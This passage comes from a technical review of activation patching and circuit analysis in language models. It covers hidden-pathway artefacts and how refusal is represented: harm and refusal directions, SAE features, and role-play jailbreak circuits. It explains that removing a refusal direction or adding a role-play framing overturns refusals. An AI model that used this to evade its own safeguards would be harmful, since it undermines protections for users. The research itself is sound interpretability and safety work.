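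Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the feedforward layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because their argument predicts such directions in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This seems to be their best evidence, since a direction that exists without any learned weights in the layer can't show what the layer has learned. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

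Tanyel and Ayvaz have since explained why patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that when we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, raising the input by 1 gives an effect of +1 along h₃, +1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, and −1 along the remaining perpendicular direction, for a total of +1.

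The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to select such parts. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B classified movie reviews, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when unnatural states matter. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of the intended class produce.

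Simple geometry makes divergence hard to avoid. Suppose a class's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates can produce a divergent state unless every combination of the coordinates' natural values already occurs. They also measured divergence in language models for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches that add the average difference between two classes. All three methods produced patched states that were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was.

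Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computations ignore it. Let ψ be those computations and X a set of natural states. The changes that ψ ignores are

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Whether adding such a v does harm depends partly on the claim. It can't affect a claim about what ψ computes as a whole, but it can affect one about the steps inside ψ, because v may change an intermediate layer without changing the output.

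Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a network that assigns an example to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B examples moved both into class A. In one example, the patch worked through a hidden pathway, because the whole sum came from a unit that is 0 for every natural example. In the other, it worked through an ordinary pathway, using a unit that natural class A examples also use.

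A patch can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patched example stayed in class A in one context but moved to a third class, C, in another, although that context would not normally have produced C.

To detect harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues find the natural states closest to the patched one and fit a flat surface to them. The divergence is the part of the patched state that lies off this surface. They add that part to other natural states and call the divergence harmful if any output changes by more than a set tolerance. They acknowledge that this test can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts, and that they have no general method for classifying harm.

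As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose the counterfactual latent loss, which trains DAS to produce patched states that resemble natural states with the same values of the relevant variables. In a repeat of the earlier Alpaca experiment, a small amount of this loss reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, a version that applies only to the causally relevant directions reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and produced directions that worked better on classes absent from training. But the loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

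### A benchmark with planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which patches succeed through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting such pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit becomes active only if an internal signal exceeds the highest value that signal reaches on any benchmark prompt. The models therefore answer all the benchmark prompts as before, but a patch can activate the units and change the answer.

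Liu and Chen tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing a singular or plural verb, and choosing "he" or "she". After each patch, they switched the planted units off. If a successful patch then stopped working, it had relied on the planted pathway. Some pathways used new neurons, and others pushed 1 or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual ranges. The pathways that were hardest to detect spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

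Their detection test, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), repeats the patched run while keeping each later feedforward neuron at the final position within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. Let L be the difference between the two answers' scores after the patch, L′ the difference with the neurons restricted, and m the typical size of this difference on natural prompts. Then

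HPC = max(0, sign(L)·(L − L′)) / m

A high value means the answer depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. One variant first moves each layer's activity to the closest point on a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activity, which can also correct unusual combinations.

The table shows how often each test gave a higher score to a successful patch that relied on a planted pathway than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

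| Test | Some neurons outside their natural range | All neurons within their natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after moving activity to the fitted surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

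On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural states scored below 0.5 in every model, so patches that relied on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than patches that relied on genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can flip the answer through a planted pathway, while a change that works through a genuine pathway often has to be larger.

The last column is the most relevant to isolating a route. The target-route experiment combines H from an ordinary run with an R that may also be within its usual range. Each value can look normal even if the pair never occurs, and the tests are least reliable in such cases.

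DAS often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on these pathways when they pushed neurons outside their ranges. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Liu and Chen also tested the models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches had an HPC above 1, meaning that restricting the neurons removed more than a typical natural score difference. But in models with planted pathways, HPC exceeded 1 in 80% to 94% of the cases with neurons outside their ranges and in at most 2.6% of the others. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore weak evidence about unusual combinations. It also comes from patches to a single state, not from experiments that isolate a route.

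The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using either the direction it would normally find or the direction in which states vary most. On the verb task, 49 of the 154 successes then had an HPC above 1. Nobody planted a pathway in this model, so these are only suspected cases.

### Checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones, which can catch patches that push a state far outside its usual range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, flags patched activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect and pernicious otherwise. But a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect, and Liu and Chen's results show that a patch can activate a hidden pathway while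 staying close to natural states.

The distance a patch moves the activations is more informative when compared with the distance at another position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patches at one token position in Gemma 3 with patches at the next. Both moved the activations by similar amounts, but their effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. This is evidence against general disruption as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only patches at the first position activate.

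Closely matched prompts at least ensure that both sets of values come from natural text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared replacing a key word with a similar one with adding random noise to it. When GPT-2 XL had to recall facts, the largest effects of patching feedforward layers were two to five times as large with noise. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, noise largely destroyed the attention pattern of a Duplicate Token head, and on some measures the head then appeared to harm performance. Matched prompts avoid this damage and usually also reduce interactions. They don't make the mixture natural, because in the first invented model H and R would conflict during the patch even if the two prompts differed by a single word.

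Researchers can also check whether noising and denoising agree. In that model, switching on the target route against the benign background raises Y by 6, while switching it off against the harmful background lowers Y by only 1. Such disagreement can indicate an unnatural state, but ordinary interactions can also cause it, as in the multiplication example. The two directions can also agree when the state is unnatural. If Y = H + 5(R − H), both give an effect of 5, although the total effect is 1 and R equals H on every prompt.

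Comparing the route's effect with the total effect would signal a possible problem in both models. If a route's effect exceeds the total, other routes must oppose it or interact negatively with it. Real networks contain opposing components, such as the Negative Name Mover heads, so an excess doesn't prove that the patch used a hidden pathway. The comparison could also miss a hidden pathway whose effect is smaller than the total.

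HPC checks more directly whether the result depends on unusual activity in later layers. It needs natural prompts that lead to each answer, and it can miss unusual combinations of normal values. It also covers only feedforward neurons at the final position, so it misses pathways through attention heads or other positions. Restricting neurons may cause later components to compensate, which would make the measured contribution less accurate.

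For a single route, researchers can also search for real prompts that produce the same combination as the patch, here a low H with a high R. If the model's preference for refusing on those prompts matches the patched result, the model at least handles that combination in ordinary use. The match could still be a coincidence, because prompts that raise R through alarming words may also affect Y through X→Y.

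## From a harmful-intent feature to a refusal

The refusal graph assumes that real models represent harmful intent separately from refusal, that the harmful-intent feature H acts on the refusal feature R, and that R acts on the reply Y. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but with different kinds of measurement. Some report a correlation, such as how well an activation predicts that a request is harmful. Others change one feature and measure its effect on the reply through all routes, which is the node's effect. Measuring the effect of the target route alone requires an experiment that involves both features.

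### Separate directions for harm and refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi's team computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using the tokens that follow the request. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both results are node effects. They don't establish what the direction represents, because the harmful requests were also the ones that the models refused.

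Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered and harmless requests that the models refused. At the last token of the request, the model's representation of a harmful request that it answered resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, it resembled those of other requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, but only the last token of the request tracked harm in all three models.

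These correlations could also arise if the later position represented harm too and the model had misjudged these requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". On a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushed the model towards a refusing word even when that word meant that the request was safe.

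Adding either direction also makes the models refuse ordinary harmless requests. For the harmfulness direction, this is the effect of H through all its routes, whether or not R lies on them. Zhao and colleagues left the relation between the two directions to future circuit analysis.

How much the two directions differ depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed both from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in layer 27, and Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. These angles describe how the model arranges its representations but don't show what causes a refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the directions may partly reflect differences in style.

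Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned both models so that harmful inputs would activate the two directions together. This cut the average success rate of attacks to less than a quarter of its previous level. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from linking the directions.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) separates correlation from node effect by using one harmfulness direction in two ways. It scores requests along the direction to test whether researchers can read harmfulness from the activations, and it adds or removes the direction to test whether this changes refusal.

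*Decided Upstream, Written Late* applies both kinds of test to Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages were closely aligned in layer 11, although the model refuses less reliably in the Indian languages. Adding the direction at every step of the response made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It refused only 4% of benign requests.

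Adding the direction in a single forward pass had no such effect. The intervention raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.7 at layer 10 but lowered it by 1.3 at the output. The output value was below −38 both with and without the intervention, so a refusal word was very unlikely at that point, presumably because the model had not yet written its reasoning. In a model that writes its reasoning before answering, measuring only the first token can miss the route.

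### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the link between the two kinds of feature in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for the sparse autoencoder features that most affected refusal. They counted the features found in all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features. These labels depend on how many categories a feature matters for, and only loosely on what it represents.

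They then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by a negative number and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they did the same to a much larger random set of features.

| Measured change | Features altered | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, as a share of their strength | Harm | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| | Random | 0.05 | 0.19 |
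| Fall in the probability of "I" as the first token | Harm | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| | Random | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The fall in the refusal features is the effect of H on R, and the fall in the probability of "I" is the effect of H on Y, each by every route. Both are node effects, and together they don't show how much of H's effect on the reply passes through R. The intervention is also extreme, because it uses negative strengths that no prompt would produce. Sparse autoencoders normally allow only zero or positive ones.

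In another experiment, which comes closer, Yeo and colleagues altered the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values, which makes R a pinned component. This did little to reduce refusal in Llama, as we would expect if harm features act mainly through refusal features. It had more effect in Gemma, where Yeo and colleagues suspect that harm features also influence refusal directly. We can't use these results to subtract H's effect with R pinned from its effect with R free, because the pinned experiment measured whether the whole reply was harmful, while the table above concerns the first token.

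Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that which features are relevant can change during an intervention. Using the same two models and 861 harmful prompts, they identified features that the models needed in order to refuse. Many of these features (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on those prompts, but many refusals returned when the intervention left them out. Prakash and colleagues infer that suppressing some features activates others that can serve the same function. A researcher who defines R from unpatched runs alone could therefore miss part of it.

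### Tests of dependence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied why a role-play framing can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, they tested whether a component's influence on refusal depends on particular later components.

Chowdhury and colleagues started with a correlation. In the late layers of three models, they compared the internal difference between harmful and benign requests with and without the framing. When the framing had overturned a refusal, 75% to 80% of the usual difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at those tokens. They point out that this pattern does not identify a mechanism that carries information from one position to the other.

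They then looked for influential components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base prompt contained a request in a role-play framing, and the source prompt was identical except that one part of the framing was missing. They measured node effects by replacing a component's output with its value from the source prompt at the tokens that introduce the reply. Across 258 requests, patching three heads in layer 15 reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For a different part of the framing, patching the feedforward layer in layer 10 reduced them by 33.3 points, and patching three heads in layer 12 reduced them by 29.5. When the base and source prompts were swapped, the same patches increased harmful answers by only 20.5, 10.9 and 1.2 points respectively.

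For the dependence tests, they patched an earlier component A and held a later component B at its value from the unpatched run. If A acts through B, holding B should weaken A's effect more than holding a comparable control component. Each test used 32 requests, so one request is about 3 percentage points. The table converts their percentages into numbers of requests.

| Component patched (A) | Component held (B) | Net fall in harmful answers, of 32 |
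|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer 10 | None | 13 |
| Feedforward layer 10 | Three selected heads in layer 12 | 13 |
| Feedforward layer 10 | Random heads in layer 12 | 11 |
| Feedforward layer 10, other requests | None | 9 |
| Feedforward layer 10, other requests | Feedforward layer 11 | 7 |
| Feedforward layer 10, other requests | Feedforward layer 13, as a control | 7 |
| Three heads in layer 15 | None | 13 |
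| Three heads in layer 15 | Feedforward layer 15 | 9 |
| Three heads in layer 15 | Feedforward layer 16, as a control | 9 |

Holding the suspected receiver fixed never weakened the effect more than holding a control fixed did. Patching feedforward layer 10 together with the selected heads in layer 12 reduced harmful answers by 17, more than patching either alone. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the components jointly influence the result but that the tests do not establish a pathway between them. They add that failing a dependence test doesn't prove that the components are independent.

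The test measures A's effect with B free minus its effect with B held. This difference is the effect of the route through B when all of A's other routes are already on. For feedforward layer 10 and the selected heads, it is 0.

But each reply counts only as harmful or not, so once A's other routes have turned a reply into a refusal, any further effect through B can't change the count. The joint result suggests this may have happened. Patching the heads alone reduced harmful answers by 11, so the two separate effects add up to 24, well above the joint effect of 17. Either patch alone may have been enough to cause a refusal for several requests.

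To tell these explanations apart, one could record the heads' output while patching only feedforward layer 10, then insert that output into a fresh run on the base prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues patched the heads alone, but with values from an ordinary source run. Those values also reflect the missing part of the framing through routes that bypass feedforward layer 10.

Even a clear result would not have described the target route, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose these components for carrying the effect of a role-play framing, not for representing harm or refusal. When they tested one proposed function for the heads in layer 15, the results depended on wording. Moving the heads' outputs between differently worded instructions of the same kind lowered harmful answers by 12.5 points in one case and raised them by 25 points in another.

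### The closest published test

No published study appears to have measured the complete route from a request through a harm feature and a refusal feature to the reply. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) comes closest, but it studies attention heads instead of features. It tests six chat models with four to eight billion parameters on pairs of prompts that differ only in one word, which makes one prompt in each pair harmful.

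They define a detection head as one that attends more strongly to the changed word when that word is harmful, and a refusal head as one whose output during the reply points along the refusal direction. They also looked for safety neurons, which are feedforward neurons whose output points in the same direction. All three definitions are correlational, so a detection head might, for instance, respond to emotive words in general.

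Chu and colleagues then set the outputs of detection heads and safety neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random components. Zeroing the selected components weakened the refusal heads' contribution, with a larger effect from the safety neurons than from the detection heads.

In a second test, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between paired prompts. In five of the six models, this clearly changed the refusal heads' contribution, by 19.5% to 34.6% in one direction and 39.4% to 70.6% in the other. This swap, an interchange intervention, measures the effect of all routes from the detection heads to the refusal heads.

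It does not, however, measure how the changed refusal heads affect the reply. Chu and colleagues have separate evidence that these components matter, since amplifying all three kinds raised the average share of safe responses under attack from 43.2% to 69.7%. But the part of the refusal heads' output that responds to the detection heads may not be the part that affects the reply. To trace the rest of the route, researchers would have to insert only the refusal heads' changed outputs into an unpatched run.

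### Designing an experiment on the complete route

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good first model because several of these studies have already examined it. Each harmful request needs a benign counterpart with the same topic, form and number of tokens. Changing one word, as Chu and colleagues do, keeps the token positions aligned, but the two words may also differ in how common or emotive they are. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their counterparts by hand, which gives more control over meaning. But they later found that one of their 520 pairs had a benign version that was still harmful, and another pair was malformed. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should therefore label both versions.

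The main analysis can use only pairs in which the model refuses the harmful request and answers the benign one, since other pairs contain no refusal to explain. Its conclusions therefore apply only to such pairs. Researchers should define the features on one group of pairs, choose layers on a second and measure the route on a third. Chowdhury and colleagues used a similar division, but 230 of the 258 pairs in their final group had appeared in earlier analyses, so they describe the final results as a replication at fixed sites, not as a test on untouched data.

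Zhao and colleagues' results suggest measuring H at the last token of the request and R at the last token of the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares patches at two positions in two three-billion-parameter models, using 160 prompt pairs and windows of up to three layers and six tokens. A similar comparison on the second group of pairs would show whether one token is enough for each feature.

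H has to come from an earlier layer than R. In Llama, the most effective refusal direction was in layer 11 for Yeo and colleagues and in layer 13 for Prakash and colleagues, so H would probably come from layer 10 or earlier. Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike at about this depth, which would be a problem if both features were measured at the same token. If the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, for example, raising H by 10 would raise R by 3 without any component computing anything, because the residual stream carries the change forward. Measuring the features at different tokens avoids this.

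The simplest definition of each feature is a difference of averages, the method Arditi's team used. H should track harm and R should track the model's behaviour on requests where the two disagree. H should also stay low on requests that mention harm without harmful intent, such as a question about a threatening letter in a novel.

Each feature must also have a node effect. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a refusal direction in Sarvam-30B that distinguished refusals well but produced at most one refusal in five trials when added. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits a refusal direction into features for apology, politeness, hedging and similar styles, only one of which writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. That study compared refusals with wrong answers, not harmful requests with benign ones, but R could be a similar mixture.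 If so, researchers would need to patch several directions together.

The outcome Y can still be a difference in log-probability, now between several refusing openings and several complying ones. Yeo and colleagues used the probability of "I", but a helpful reply can also begin with "I". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the difference between the scores of the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. It rescales this difference so that 0 means the patch has no effect and 1 means it fully reproduces the other prompt's behaviour. Rescaling makes different prompt pairs comparable, but it gives erratic results when the two prompts barely differ in Y.

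Researchers should also check some complete replies. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a language model used to label refusals agreed with human auditors on 92.5% of 600 examples, and it mislabeled answers as refusals more often than refusals as answers. Benign requests are enough for this check, and the runs on harmful requests need only first-token probabilities, so nobody has to generate a harmful reply.

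### The patched runs and their controls

For each pair, six runs carry out the three-run procedure in both directions:

| Run | Request | Values inserted | Values recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | None | H, Y |
| 2 | Benign | None | H, Y |
| 3 | Benign | H from run 1 | R, Y |
| 4 | Benign | R from run 3 | Y |
| 5 | Harmful | H from run 2 | R, Y |
| 6 | Harmful | R from run 5 | Y |

The route's effect is Y in run 4 minus Y in run 2 against the benign background, and Y in run 1 minus Y in run 6 against the harmful background. Runs 3 and 5 also give H's node effect in each direction, so no extra runs are needed. If R changes in run 3 but Y doesn't change in run 4, harmful intent reaches the refusal feature but doesn't affect the opening of the reply through it.

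Several controls would help to interpret the results:

- **Unchanged values.** Inserting the values that a run already contains should leave Y as it was. If it doesn't, the patching code has a fault.
- **A random direction.** Researchers can change a random direction by the same amount as H in run 3, then carry the resulting R into run 4. In the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, random features lowered Llama's refusal features by 19%, so some response in R is likely.
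- **A second benign request.** If H comes from another benign request instead of the harmful one, any effect reflects differences that have nothing to do with harm.
- **Different wording.** The route's effect should survive rewording of both requests, unlike the head functions that Chowdhury and colleagues tested.
- **Natural combinations.** Run 4 combines a low H with a raised R, so researchers should look for real prompts with the same combination.

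With 32 pairs and a yes-or-no outcome, holding random heads changed the result by two requests, as much as some of the effects under study. A continuous Y and several hundred pairs would give a much more precise estimate.

For a model that reasons before it answers, researchers can hold the text of a response fixed and patch at each position. This would cover effects that build up over many tokens, like those in Sarvam-30B, but it would require values of H and R for every position, and the result would be specific to that response.

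### Components between the two features

If we set H directly, H becomes the cause and is no longer a recanting witness for the target route. But the arrow from H to R can include intermediate components, and one of these may be a recanting witness. For example, an attention head M that reads H is one if it affects both R and later components that influence the reply without using R.

The six runs supply both of the values that M needs, one in run 3 and the other in run 4. But researchers who want to know how H reaches R must decide what M may do in run 3. An invented model shows the choice:

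M = H

R = H + 2M

Y = R + 4M

All three variables start at 0, and we set H to 1.

| What we allow | R | Y |
|---|---|---|
| H affects everything | 3 | 7 |
| H affects Y only through R, and M is free to respond on the way to R | 3 | 3 |
| H affects Y only through R, with M held at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H affects Y only through M and then R | 2 | 2 |

The experiment measures the influence of H on R by any route if M is free, and only the influence that bypasses M if M is held fixed. Both measurements are equally accurate, and the choice between them depends on the claim being tested. If someone claims that the model refuses because it recognises harmful intent, M should be free, since the claim doesn't depend on how the information travels. If the claim is that one particular head carries the information, the experiment should hold the other heads fixed.

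The effects of 1 and 2 add up to 3 only because the model is a weighted sum. If R were H × M, it would be 0 with M held at 0, 0 if only M carried the change, and 1 if both connections carried it. A researcher who tested each connection separately would wrongly conclude that H has no influence on R.

In a real transformer, information moves between token positions only through attention heads. If H is at the last token of the request and R is at the last token of the prompt, holding every head between them at its benign value guarantees that H has no effect on R, whatever the model has learned. The "direct connection from H to R" is therefore undefined until researchers specify which heads may carry it.

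Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, so even four intervening layers contain 128. Researchers could free one head at a time and hold the others fixed, which would find heads that can carry the signal alone. They could also hold one head fixed at a time and free the others, which would find heads that the others can't replace. The two searches can rank the heads differently, just as noising and denoising can.

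The experiment also misses some earlier influence, because the last token of the prompt can attend to the request in layers before the one where we set H. Any information about harm that it collects in those layers stays at its benign value in run 3, so it counts towards the route from the request to R that avoids H. Choosing an earlier layer for H would include more of this influence, but the model may not yet have computed a clear representation of harm there.

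### What a learned feature leaves out

Sparse autoencoders can separate concepts more finely than a single direction can, but they leave a reconstruction error. Yeo and colleagues write an activation h as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each a is the strength of a feature, each v is that feature's direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the error. We can patch one feature in the same way as a single direction, by changing only its strength, and leave ε at its base value. Prakash and colleagues likewise restore the error after removing features, so that they test the features and not the quality of the reconstruction.

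The error can still contain part of the route. Suppose R depends on a weighted sum of the activation's parts, and the harmful request raises this sum by 10 units. The chosen harm features might account for 6 of those units, other features for 1 and the error for 3. Patching the harm features would transmit 6 units to R, and the other 4 would count as influence that bypasses H. The experiment would underestimate the role of harmful intent if the other features and the error also represented it.

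There is also a risk of error in the opposite direction. Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders that had learned their features from base models, before those models were trained for chat. They found that the features transfer well to the chat models, but some had no obvious connection to harm or refusal. If a supposed harm feature also responds to, say, the format of a request, the route's effect will include the influence of the format too.

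Setting a feature may not produce the intended feature strengths. The autoencoder in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* represents each activation with 50 of 32,768 features. If we add a feature to an activation and run the autoencoder again, the new feature may displace one of the 50, or its strength may differ from the one we set. Researchers should therefore measure all the features again after each patch.

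To test how much the reconstruction error ε matters, researchers can patch ε alone from the harmful run into the benign one and measure R. If R barely changes, the error has little effect on R by itself. If R changes substantially, the features give an incomplete account of H. Researchers can also repeat the six runs with a simple direction for H, which leaves no reconstruction error, to see whether the estimate for the route depends on the choice of autoencoder.

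## What a circuit claim can conclude from patched routes

Suppose researchers do the six runs on several hundred pairs of requests and find that switching on the target route alone makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct clearly more likely to refuse the benign request. They might then write that the model refuses because its harmful-intent feature activates its refusal feature. That sentence could mean at least five things, and the experiment supports only some of them.

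| Claim | Test that would support it | What a path-specific effect contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The route has an effect | Change only this route between matched prompts, and compare the result with controls | It is the quantity in question, for one choice of background |
| The route is sufficient | Let only this route carry the harmful value, and check that the full refusal appears | Supports the claim if it is about as large as the total effect |
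| The route is necessary | Let every route except this one carry the harmful value, and check that the refusal disappears | Supports the claim for those prompts, with all other routes intact |
| No other route does the same job | Search for other routes or circuits that produce the behaviour | Nothing, because it concerns one route |
| The route carries out a particular algorithm | Check that patching each step has the effect the algorithm predicts, and test rival algorithms too | Shows that a signal passes, but not what the steps compute |

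A route can be necessary without being sufficient, like the route that bypasses the refusal feature (X→H→Y) in the multiplication example. Switching off only this route on the harmful request lowers Y from 2 to 0, but switching on only this route on the benign request leaves Y at 0. A route can also be sufficient without being necessary, if another route is enough on its own. Patching in one direction therefore can't support claims of both necessity and sufficiency.

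### Effects that have little to do with the task

Even the claim that something has an effect can mislead if the replacement values don't come from a matched prompt. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The effect also appeared on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

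But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed something the model needs for any question in this format. There was no sign that it removed information about Paris in particular. The comparison with random neurons could not have shown this.

Whole circuits can have the same problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, including addition, the task with Mary and John, and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

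| Units in the circuit | Median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost when the zeroed circuit is the task's own |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples, but zeroing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. A second estimation method gave the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for components. The component circuits of different tasks overlap largely in feedforward layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B.

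If every reply depends on a layer, a route through that layer could seem important to refusal for that reason alone. Matched prompts reduce this risk, and researchers can also check whether the same patch affects an unrelated output.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an extreme case in GPT-2 of a route that was nearly sufficient for a task but not necessary. The route has three connections and runs from the input through the first feedforward layer and attention head 10.7 to the output. With every other connection set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time on the names task. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model closes the route, yet the model still chose the right name at least 99.8% of the time.

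Removing any two of the connections lowered accuracy to about 31%. Removing one had already closed the route, so the extra damage from removing a second must involve other routes that share these connections. Showing that a set of connections is necessary therefore doesn't show that the route they form is necessary.

The answer also depended on how broadly Chen and colleagues defined the task. When they searched for circuits that avoided all three connections, they found none that exceeded 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find working circuits when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

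The three-connection circuit may not use the full model's method. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The circuit supplies only the head's value input. With no signal in its queries and keys, the head should attend about equally to every position. This would lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", so the circuit would reach the right answer by counting names. This explanation is inferred from the circuit's layout and could be checked against the head's attention weights.

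### One set of effects, many explanations

The recanting witness theorem concerns whether data determine an effect on a given graph. In a network, researchers can compute every such effect exactly, but they still have to decide which routes belong in the explanation and what the variables along them mean. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to list the candidates.

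Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test inputs. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There were about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
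- **Algorithm first.** They counted 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas fitted perfectly, with 159 placements between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

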